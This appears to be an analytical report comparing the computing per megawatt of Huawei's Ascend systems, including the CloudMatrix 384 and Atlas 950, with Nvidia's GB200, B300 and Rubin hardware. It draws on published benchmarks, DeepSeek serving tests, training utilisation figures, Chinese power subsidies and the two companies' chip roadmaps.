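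Huawei doesn't seem to have published a power figure for the CloudMatrix 384 or for the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, the hardware behind it, though it has for older and newer systems. Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* lists a maximum of 43 kW for a cabinet of 64 earlier Ascend chips, or about 670 watts per chip. Each 910C combines two processors, so a CloudMatrix has 768 processors. At 670 watts each, they would use about 515 kW, not counting the optical links between racks. This check is crude because the earlier chips had a different design, but it makes 559 kW look plausible and 350 kW look low.

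Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* lists about 100 kW per cabinet of 64 chips for the successor to the CloudMatrix. According to Lockwood, the largest version has 128 cabinets of chips and 32 of communications equipment, so multiplying 100 kW by the number of chip cabinets would leave out a fifth of the cabinets.

Other published figures may rely on the same SemiAnalysis estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power and performs 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second on Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI counts an Ascend chip's 8-bit speed as double its 16-bit speed, so the site has about 470 PFLOP/s of FP16 computing per megawatt. Multiplying by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for IT equipment outside the AI servers, gives 537 PFLOP/s per megawatt, the same as the CloudMatrix figure. Epoch AI probably used the 559 kW estimate or something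 close to it, in which case its Horinger figure is not an independent check, though the match could be a coincidence because the site also has older chips.

### Shorter number formats

The ratio of 2.3 applies to 16-bit numbers. In shorter formats, a GB200 NVL72 reaches 360 PFLOP/s (FP8) and 720 PFLOP/s (FP4). The Ascend 910C supports FP16, BF16 and INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) but has no native FP8 or FP4 mode. If the Ascend has to run an FP8 job in 16-bit arithmetic, the CloudMatrix still gets 537 PFLOP/s per megawatt while the Nvidia rack gets about 2,480, which raises the ratio to 4.6. For an FP4 job, the ratio would be 9.2.

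INT8 can narrow this gap. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that the 910C can do 8-bit work in INT8 about as efficiently as a chip with native FP8. INT8 represents 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, while FP8 uses some of its bits as an exponent, which gives it a much wider range and finer steps near zero. Engineers can usually rescale the numbers in a finished model to fit INT8 with little loss of quality. This is harder in training, where the numbers vary more in size, so developers normally train in floating-point formats.

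Published test results indicate that the 910C's speed in INT8 is about 1,500 trillion operations per second. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that each chip processed 6,688 tokens (words or parts of words) of users' prompts per second. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* gives 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of chip speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the estimate. The corresponding results for generating answers, 1,943 and 1.29 tokens, give the same speed.

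At 1,500 trillion operations per second per chip, a CloudMatrix would reach about 576 PFLOP/s in INT8, or 1,030 PFLOP/s per megawatt. Nvidia's advantage per megawatt would then be about 2.4 times for a model that runs well in INT8, almost the same as in 16-bit work. It would be up to 4.6 times for FP8 training that the Ascend has to do in 16 bits.

The INT8 speed might also explain the 2.6 in SemiAnalysis's subtitle. Half of 1,500 trillion is 750 trillion, slightly less than the 780 trillion in the early table. Using 750 trillion for the Ascend and 135 kW for the Nvidia rack raises the 16-bit ratio to 2.6. There's no evidence that SemiAnalysis calculated it this way, but small changes in the inputs are enough to move the result between 2.3 and 2.6.

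Nvidia's headline speeds can exaggerate the gap much further. Nvidia's specification table lists 360 PFLOP/s in BF16 and 720 PFLOP/s in FP8 for the GB200 NVL72, both twice the dense speeds. For FP4 it lists 1,440 PFLOP/s with sparsity and 720 without. heise quotes the 1,440 shortly after giving 300 PFLOP/s for the CloudMatrix in BF16. Dividing each number by its system's power would make Nvidia's rack look 18 times as efficient. That factor is the product of 2.3 from the 16-bit gap, 4 from the shorter format and 2 from sparsity.

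### Memory

The gap is much smaller for memory. The CloudMatrix has 49.2 TB of high-bandwidth memory, or about 88 TB per megawatt. The Nvidia rack has 13.8 TB, or about 95 TB per megawatt, which is only 8% more. SemiAnalysis's newer page and Nvidia's specifications list slightly less usable memory for the Nvidia rack, 13.4 TB, which reduces its lead to 5%.

Huawei's system needs 1.8 times as much power as the Nvidia rack for each unit of memory bandwidth. Each 910C gets 3.2 TB/s from HBM2E, an older type of memory, while a Blackwell chip gets 8 TB/s. But the 910C is even further behind in arithmetic, so it has about 28% more bandwidth than a Blackwell chip for each operation it can do. A job that spends most of its time waiting for memory would therefore have a smaller power penalty on Huawei's system than the 16-bit ratio implies.

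The table gives each measure per megawatt, using 559 kW for the CloudMatrix and 145 kW for the Nvidia rack. The last two columns show the Nvidia rack's result as a multiple of the CloudMatrix's, first at 145 kW and then at SemiAnalysis's newer figure of about 135 kW.

| Per megawatt | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio at 145 kW | Ratio at 135 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed (PFLOP/s) | 537 | 1,241 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
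| 8-bit speed, Ascend using INT8 (PFLOP/s) | 1,030 | 2,483 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 8-bit speed, Ascend using 16 bits (PFLOP/s) | 537 | 2,483 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 4-bit speed, Ascend using INT8 (PFLOP/s) | 1,030 | 4,966 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 4-bit speed, Ascend using 16 bits (PFLOP/s) | 537 | 4,966 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2,199 | 3,972 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 88 | 95 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Links between chips in the system (Tb/s) | 1,923 | 3,575 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
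| Links to other systems (Tb/s) | 275 | 199 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The CloudMatrix leads only in the last row, because each chip in either system has a 400-gigabit external connection and Huawei's system has more chips per megawatt.

Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs by September 2026, according to Lockwood. With the full 384 chips each, 1,000 of them would draw about 559 MW before building overhead and reach 300,000 PFLOP/s in BF16. At 145 kW each, Nvidia racks would need about 242 MW to match that peak speed, 309 MW to match the memory bandwidth, and 517 MW to match the memory capacity.

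## Does the gap on paper hold in real training and inference?

Published tests suggest that the gap is a little smaller in inference than peak speeds imply, and probably larger in training. Nvidia's lead of 2.3 to 2.5 times over the CloudMatrix 384 is based on peak speeds, so the real lead is smaller if Huawei's chips run closer to their peak than Nvidia's do, and larger if they run further from it. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the electricity both companies' systems use for the same AI job, so comparisons usually combine a measured speed with an estimate of power.

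### Serving DeepSeek-R1

The most detailed test is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by researchers at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a company that helped Huawei tune the software. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, in INT8 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. Of these, 96 read users' prompts (prefill) and 160 wrote the answers (decode). For Nvidia chips, they used published speeds for DeepSeek's own H800s and for H100s running SGLang, a program for serving models, instead of running their own tests.

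The Ascend's reported lead over Nvidia's chips in computing efficiency holds only relative to each chip's peak speed. Its best prefill result, 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed, is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across chips. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to a few of its 256 specialised parts, or experts, so some chips get more work than others. Without the assumption of an even spread, the Ascend reached 3.76 and the H100 3.18. In decode, the Ascend reached 1.29 and the H100 1.10. But each Ascend processed about 10% fewer tokens per second than an H100 at both stages.

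Dividing by peak speed also favours the 910C because that chip has about 26% more memory bandwidth per 8-bit operation than an H100. The extra bandwidth helps most in decode.

The evaluation covers speed, delay and accuracy but not electricity use. As a rough estimate, the CloudMatrix's 559 kW comes to 1,456 watts per chip, and Epoch AI's server multiplier of 1.82 gives 1,274 watts for an H100. Neither figure includes cooling for the whole building.

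| | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | H100 with SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 5,655 | 6,288 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 |
| Estimated power per chip | 1,456 W | 1,274 W |
| Prefill, tokens per joule | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Decode, tokens per joule | 1.3 | 1.7 |

On these estimates, an H100 produces about 1.3 times as many tokens per joule as a 910C, compared with the 1.5 times or so that peak 8-bit speeds would predict. The decode comparison slightly favours Nvidia because the H100s took 55.6 milliseconds per output token and the Ascends took 49.4, and a chip can serve more users at once if it is allowed to answer more slowly.

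Other results for the 910C are both better and worse than this one. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), Huawei's engineers report 2,400 tokens per second per chip in decode, also at 50 milliseconds per token. That would make the 910C almost as efficient as the H100. The 60% figure in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* would instead give the H100 about 1.9 times as many tokens per joule as the 910C. The Huawei figure at least comes with a description of the test.

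The gap is wider against Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A GB200 NVL72 has about 1.6 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed per watt, so it would produce about twice as many tokens per joule as a CloudMatrix if it used the same share of its peak speed as the H100 does. It probably uses a larger share, because models like DeepSeek-R1 make chips exchange data constantly and the rack has fast direct links between its 72 chips. Fast links are also part of the reason the CloudMatrix performed well. With 256 processors, it took 149 microseconds to collect the experts' results, compared with 360 for H800s communicating over an ordinary data-centre network. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation for the newer GB300 NVL72 on recent open models. That is a vendor's best case, but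 even a small fraction of it would exceed 1.6 times.

How quickly users want answers can matter more than the hardware. When Huawei's team cut the permitted delay from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, each chip's output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second, because it could serve only 8 requests at once instead of 96. If power stayed the same, each token would take 3.6 times as much electricity. Power would probably fall somewhat with fewer requests, so the increase may be smaller.

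### Three to five Ascends for one B300

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Such estimates are rare from a customer that uses both companies' chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested this estimate by modeling how fast the hardware could run DeepSeek V4 Pro.

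Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day. Allowing for downtime and uneven demand, a more realistic figure is 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, or 194 to 300 million per chip. In a public benchmark, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300 chips, processed about 79 billion a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. By these figures, one B300 matches 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. Cunningham settles on three to five, which is reasonable because the Nvidia test used shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia's chips.

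If each Ascend uses 1.46 kW, including its share of the system, three to five of them draw 4.4 to 7.3 kW. Cunningham's figure of 23 MW for the whole fleet also works out to 1.46 kW per chip, probably because it comes from the same SemiAnalysis estimate. If a B300 draws about 2 kW, like the Blackwell chips in a GB200 rack, Huawei's chips need 2.2 to 3.6 times as much power for the same output. The B300 is a later chip and may draw more. At 2.4 kW, the range would be 1.8 to 3.0, which still includes the ratio of 2.3 from peak speeds.

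Cunningham also estimates that the Ascend 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the newer Ascend 950DT, and that the 950DT roughly matches Nvidia's GB300 on this measure. The second estimate is hard to accept. In the same model, a GB300 chip produces 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as a 950DT, so equal energy per token would require the 950DT to draw only about a third as much power, or 0.6 to 0.8 kW. Huawei's cabinet figure for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD works out at almost 1.6 kW per chip. The mismatch may arise because Huawei's figure is a maximum well above normal use, or because Cunningham counted only the chip.

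### Software changes the answer

Tokens per megawatt can rise quickly on unchanged hardware. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200 for SemiAnalysis. At 50 tokens per second per user, output rose from about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the model's release in April 2026 to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The power allowance stayed at about 2.17 kW per chip, including the building's overhead, so the whole gain came from software. This roughly 1.7-fold increase is not much smaller than the gap between the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack.

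AMD's MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in the same tests, though from a starting point of only one or two tokens per second for each user. Ascend chips also depend heavily on software work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, another widely used serving program, as a separate and fast-changing plug-in that rewrites much of the original. The plug-in supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and these vary by version. A well-tuned Huawei demonstration may therefore overstate the computing an ordinary Ascend customer gets per megawatt.

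Researchers have measured energy per token directly on Nvidia chips. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), for example, covers single H100s and H200s. Even these two are hard to compare cleanly, because the H100 is rated at 700 watts and the H200 version at 600, and they sat in different servers. No equivalent study of Ascend data-centre chips seems to exist. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published microbenchmarks of Huawei's Ascend 950PR. These test individual operations and can show how close a chip comes to its rated speed, but a whole system's efficiency also depends on its network and on how heavily it is used.

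### Subsidised electricity

Chinese technology companies have complained about the cost of running domestic chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among those facing higher electricity costs after Beijing banned purchases of Nvidia's AI chips. In early November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut the power bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half. Provinces offering the subsidies included Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and data centres using foreign chips did not qualify.

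Reuters' *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips* and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) both attribute the story to the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Their coverage shows that major outlets took the report seriously but doesn't independently confirm it.

The evidence for the extra power use is weaker. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* cites unnamed experts who say that current Chinese chips need 30% to 50% more electricity per token than Nvidia's H20. This figure can't be compared with the Blackwell ratios because its baseline is the H20.

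The 30% to 50% penalty for Huawei is plausible, even though the H20 does much less arithmetic per watt than Huawei's system. Epoch AI's server multiplier puts the H20 at about 730 watts per chip. On that rough basis, the CloudMatrix has 2.6 times the H20's 16-bit speed per watt, while the H20 has 2.5 times the CloudMatrix's memory bandwidth per watt. The penalty lies between these extremes, as one would expect for inference that is partly limited by memory bandwidth. Training depends more on arithmetic, so the CloudMatrix should easily beat the H20 per watt there.

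A 50% subsidy would more than cancel such a penalty, because a data centre that used 1.3 to 1.5 times as much electricity at half the price would pay 65% to 75% of the H20 electricity bill for the same tokens. The complaints are a little surprising, because a year of electricity costs only about 3% of a CloudMatrix's purchase price at the low rates available in some regions. Companies would have more reason to complain if they paid more for electricity or used domestic chips less efficient than Huawei's.

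### Utilisation in training

In training, developers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations that the model mathematically requires. Huawei reports 30.0% for *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup on about 4,000 chips. The team raised utilisation by reorganising communication between chips, using memory more carefully and spreading work more evenly among the model's experts. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 1.6 times per chip, which is consistent with the rise in MFU.

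The result comes only from Huawei, which compared it with its own less tuned run instead of an Nvidia cluster. The team also designed the model to suit the hardware, choosing its shape from about 10,000 simulated configurations. A customer training a different design might get lower utilisation. But the team simulated the older Ascend 910B platform, and the faster links in a CloudMatrix might raise utilisation. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) applies the same methods to a smaller model and reports a relative increase of 35%.

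Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for its Llama 3 models in 2024, on up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token, so it keeps chips busy more easily than a mixture-of-experts model does, and part of the difference comes from the models. If 30% and 40% were typical of the two companies' chips, the 16-bit gap per watt would grow from 2.3 times to about 3.1 times. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares utilisation and joules per token for the two Nvidia generations, and lists hardware failures among the newer one's problems. The GB200 rack may not reach an H100 cluster's utilisation either.

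MFU figures from different teams are also hard to compare because teams count differently. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which reports training tests on Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, counts only the experts that a token activates and only the half of the word-to-word comparisons that a language model needs when reading from left to right. Counting every expert and comparison would give a higher percentage for the same run. The paper divides by a peak speed of about 353 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which probably refers to one of the two processors in a 910C. Half of the 910C's usual 780 trillion is 390 trillion, so a run that scored 30% against the lower peak would score only 27% against the higher one.

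MFU figures normally cover only the time when a run is making progress, but a cluster also loses time to failures, restarts and saving its work. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend run makes progress 40% to 75% of the time, and combines this with Huawei's 30% MFU. On these figures, a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of a 910C or 950DT, with only about five times the raw computation. With the same assumptions about chip power as before, training on 910Cs would need roughly five to seven times as much electricity. This is the largest estimate of the gap, and it rests on one vendor's result and a guess about downtime.

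### R2 and the models that followed

DeepSeek had trouble training on Ascend chips at first. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on them for R2, its planned successor to R1, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits a view in the Tom's Hardware article with the 60% figure, that long-term training reliability is a critical weakness of Chinese processors. An abandoned run uses electricity without producing a model, and MFU figures from successful runs leave out that electricity.

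Several developers have since reported success with domestic chips, though it is often unclear how much of the training they did on them. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, according to Cunningham, but nobody specified which stage. Post-training, in which developers refine a model, consists largely of generating and scoring answers, so it resembles inference, where Ascend is more competitive. Pre-training, the long first stage, is much more demanding. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could support much of DeepSeek's post-training, but that the evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

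The Chinese delivery company Meituan makes a stronger claim, that it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens, at six operations per active parameter per token, takes about 10^25 FLOP. Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 GB, which rules out the 910C and points to the 910B or something similar. At 30% MFU, Cunningham's central estimate is 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on the full cluster.

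That estimate implies that the chips averaged only about 17% of their peak speed over the whole run, if each could do 400 trillion FLOP/s at peak. Meituan has not disclosed its utilisation, failure rate or training time. Its account is plausible and is evidence that Chinese companies can finish such a run on domestic chips, but it doesn't show how much electricity the run used. China Telecom and Huawei likewise report in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) that they trained models entirely on Ascend chips, the largest with more than a trillion parameters. The largest developers still seem to prefer Nvidia. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

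### A Chinese supercomputer at the top of the list

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by measured speed and often gives their power as well, a combination missing for Ascend. The Chinese system LineShine, in Shenzhen, led the list in both June and November 2026. It reached 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 operations per second) while drawing 42.22 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

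| System | Measured 64-bit speed (exaflops) | Power (MW) | PFLOP/s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 42.22 | 52 |
| El Capitan (United States) | 1.809 | 29.69 | 61 |
| Frontier (United States) | 1.353 | 24.61 | 55 |
| Aurora (United States) | 1.012 | 38.70 | 26 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 15.79 | 63 |

On the test used to rank supercomputers, El Capitan is only 17% more efficient than LineShine, and LineShine is twice as efficient as Aurora. But that test solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. LineShine has only general-purpose processors and no AI accelerators. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it reached 7.92 exaflops in a version of the test that does most of its work in shorter formats. If LineShine drew the same power as in the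 64-bit test, that is about 188 PFLOP/s per megawatt, roughly a third of the CloudMatrix's peak 16-bit performance per megawatt.

LineShine is also weak evidence about Chinese chipmaking. Its builders have not disclosed who developed its LX2 processor, though analysts at Jon Peddie Research have described it as Huawei's, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026).

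## Is the gap growing or shrinking?

The gap in speed per chip between Huawei and Nvidia is growing. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach roughly 17.5 times in 2027. The gap in computing per megawatt is smaller, because faster chips usually draw more power, and it is harder to forecast. It will probably grow too, from 4 or 5 times now to perhaps 7 to 14 times once Nvidia's Rubin chips replace the Blackwell generation.

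### The two roadmaps

Huawei plans a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each about twice as fast as the last. Eric Xu announced the speeds and original dates for the 950, 960 and 970 in a company keynote (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960 forward. The training version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026).

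In the table, the memory figures for the 960 and 970 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the Nvidia speeds come from Epoch AI. The 35 PFLOP/s for Rubin follows from Epoch AI's 17.5-fold per-chip gap between Rubin and the Ascend 950. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Chip | Peak FP4 speed (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power per chip, including its share of the system | Status in late 2026 |
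|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 1.6 | – | In mass production |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | about 1.6 kW | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | 4 | 9.6 | – | Due in 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 8 | 14.4 | – | Due in 2028 |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 10 | 8 | 1.9–2.0 kW | Shipping |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 13.5 | 8 | 2.0–2.4 kW (assumed) | Shipping |
| Rubin | about 35 | 22 | – | Running at several cloud companies |
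| Feynman | – | – | – | Expected in 2028 |

The 1.6 kW for the 950DT is based on Huawei's cabinet maximum and leaves out the network cabinets.

Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 of the chips and reaches about 8,000 PFLOP/s in FP8. At 100 kW each, its 128 chip cabinets would draw 12.8 MW. The systems in use may be much smaller, since *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) gives a maximum of 1,024 chips for this generation. Epoch AI describes the 8,192-chip version as eight pods of 1,024, so customers may be buying single pods.

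NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reports more than 1,000 sales of the Atlas 950, but that figure probably counts older 910C systems, as it does in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

The Atlas 960E, which Huawei announced in September 2026, has up to 4,096 chips and the same 8,000 PFLOP/s in FP8. Huawei (2026) claims that new optical parts cut its power use by more than 550 kW. These parts turn electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip. The system uses 5,500 of them in place of the 48,000 separate optical modules it would traditionally need. The two counts are at least consistent, because both sets of parts carry about 39,000 terabits per second in total.

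The saving is modest relative to the system's total power draw. If a 960 draws one to two times as much power as a 950DT, the 960E draws 6.4 to 12.8 MW, and saving 550 kW raises its computing per megawatt by 4% to 9%. Huawei compared the 960E with a hypothetical design, so the improvement over the Atlas 950 could be smaller or larger.

### Why the two gaps differ

The two gaps are related by a simple division:

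gap in computing per megawatt = gap in speed per chip ÷ ratio of power per chip

A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack is five times as fast as an Ascend 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic but draws about 1.3 times as much power, so it does about 3.9 times as much computing per megawatt. A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT and, if it draws 2.0 to 2.4 kW, does 4.4 to 5.3 times as much computing per megawatt.

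The same division gives a range for Rubin. If a Rubin rack draws the same 145 kW as a GB200 rack, it would provide about 14 times as much computing per megawatt as the 950DT, or about 7 times as much if it draws twice that power. Huawei's own comparison gives nearly the same range. Xu said one Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of one Rubin rack (then called NVL144). For the two to be equally efficient, the Rubin rack would have to draw 1.9 MW.

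Huawei's earlier launch of the Ascend 960 could roughly halve the gap in speed per chip that Epoch AI expects for 2027. Rubin, at 35 PFLOP/s, is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 but only about 9 times as fast as the 960. The gap in computing per megawatt may hardly change, because Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both Ascend chips on the same process. Most of the doubling in speed would then have to come from putting more silicon in each package, and twice the silicon draws about twice the power at the same energy per operation.

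For the 970, Epoch AI expects Huawei to move to a process with only 20% more transistors per unit of area, and it calls Huawei's plan for these years largely a packaging roadmap. A state that follows such a plan gets faster chips every year but not much more computing per megawatt.

Nvidia is also making its packages bigger, so its gains per chip overstate its gains per megawatt. But it moves to a denser process with each major generation. Feynman will probably use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process and stack two layers of logic, which Epoch AI estimates would give it nearly four times the density of Ascend chips of that time. Nobody has published a power figure for Feynman.

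### How much better is Rubin per megawatt?

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. In a post on a group of Rubin racks, Nvidia claims up to 4 times Blackwell's training performance and up to 10 times its inference performance per watt. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on coding tasks done by an AI agent.

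Peak speed alone probably can't account for the claimed 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. At 35 PFLOP/s, a Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200's Blackwell chip, so it would have to use about a third less power to be 5.4 times as efficient. Nvidia also advertises 60,000 PFLOP/s for 1,152 Rubin chips, or 52 per chip, though this total may include other accelerators in the group. Even at 52 PFLOP/s, a Rubin chip would have to draw slightly less power than a Blackwell chip. The claim more likely describes output on a particular job, where Rubin also benefits from 2.75 times the memory bandwidth and twice the link speed.

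Better cooling may account for some of the gain. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin. That drop would raise computing per megawatt at the facility's meter by about 14% even if the chips were identical.

An outside estimate is much lower. SemiAnalysis modelled Rubin racks earning 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. The same analysis found up to 67 times the throughput for the same total cost when each user receives 170 tokens per second. Both results can hold because older racks do badly when responses must be very fast, but operators can run them at slower speeds. Revenue also depends on what customers pay for faster answers, so 39% is only a rough guide to the gain in tokens and an even weaker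 guide to the gain in training.

### A puzzle at Horinger

Epoch AI's data on Huawei's Horinger campus suggest that Huawei's computing per megawatt is falling. The campus now has an estimated 81,000 H100e from Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 MW of IT power, or about 476 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that Building 6, which it expects to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950 chips, will raise the total from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e and IT power from 216 to 351 MW. The building would therefore add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or about 274 H100e per megawatt.

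Most of the drop comes from Epoch AI's scoring rule, which uses 16-bit speeds for the 910C and 8-bit speeds for the 950DT. A 910C therefore counts as 0.79 of an H100, and a 950DT, at 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, counts as 0.51. These scores differ by a factor of 1.56, out of a total factor of 1.74.

The power assumed for each chip accounts for much less. Epoch AI multiplies 100,000 chips by the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Dividing 135 MW by the resulting 76,000 chips gives 1.78 kW each, compared with 1.66 kW for each 910C in the older halls. The new chip's higher power contributes a factor of 1.07. Rounding and the older 910B chips could account for the rest.

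The 1.78 kW is probably based on Huawei's cabinet figure of 1.56 kW, since multiplying that by Epoch AI's usual 1.14 for other IT equipment gives 1.78 kW. If so, it is a maximum. Epoch AI also notes that it couldn't find the rated power of some Chinese chips. Building 6 would match the older halls only if a 950DT drew about 0.93 kW, 40% less than the cabinet figure. Cunningham's claim that the 950DT matches Nvidia's GB300 in energy per token implies 0.6 to 0.8 kW, which would give Building 6 roughly 550 to 740 H100e per megawatt.

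Whether the new hall is less efficient depends on the work it does. The table uses Epoch AI's power figures and assumes that the 950DT runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit.

| PFLOP/s per megawatt of IT power | Older halls (910C) | Building 6 (950DT) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit work | 470 | 271 |
| 8-bit work, 910C using INT8 | about 900 | 542 |
| 8-bit work, 910C using 16 bits | 470 | 542 |
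| 4-bit work, 910C using INT8 | about 900 | 1,084 |
| 4-bit work, 910C using 16 bits | 470 | 1,084 |

Building 6 would do about 15% more FP8 training per megawatt than the older halls, although its score in H100e per megawatt is 42% lower. It would do about 40% less 16-bit work or INT8 inference per megawatt. Huawei also claims that HiF8, the 950's own 8-bit format, is nearly as precise as FP16. If so, some jobs that needed 16 bits on a 910C could run at the 8-bit speed on a 950.

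On paper, the new chip does lose 16-bit performance. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two processors from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC can make smaller processors with fewer defects. The new chip has 60% of the old one's silicon and, on the assumption above, 64% of its 16-bit speed.

Huawei's own performance claims are similarly mixed. Xu said that an Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system and run them 26.5 times as fast. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips and draws about 23 times as much power, assuming 12.8 MW for the Atlas 950 and SemiAnalysis's figure of 559 kW for the 384-chip system. On these numbers, training output per megawatt would fall by about a quarter, and inference output per megawatt would rise by about 16%. Adding the power of the network cabinets would lower both results.

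Moving from the 910C to the 950DT widens Huawei's disadvantage per megawatt against Nvidia's GB200 in 16-bit work and narrows it in FP8 work, even without counting Rubin. The GB200 rack delivers 2.3 times as much computing per megawatt as the 910C-based CloudMatrix in 16-bit work, and 4.6 times as much in FP8 work, which the 910C has to do in 16 bits. Against the 950DT-based Atlas 950, the ratio is about 3.9 in both.

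### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that these chips would be only part of DeepSeek's plans in the region, which are expected to reach a gigawatt. DeepSeek intends to run models on the chips and doesn't currently plan to train on them.

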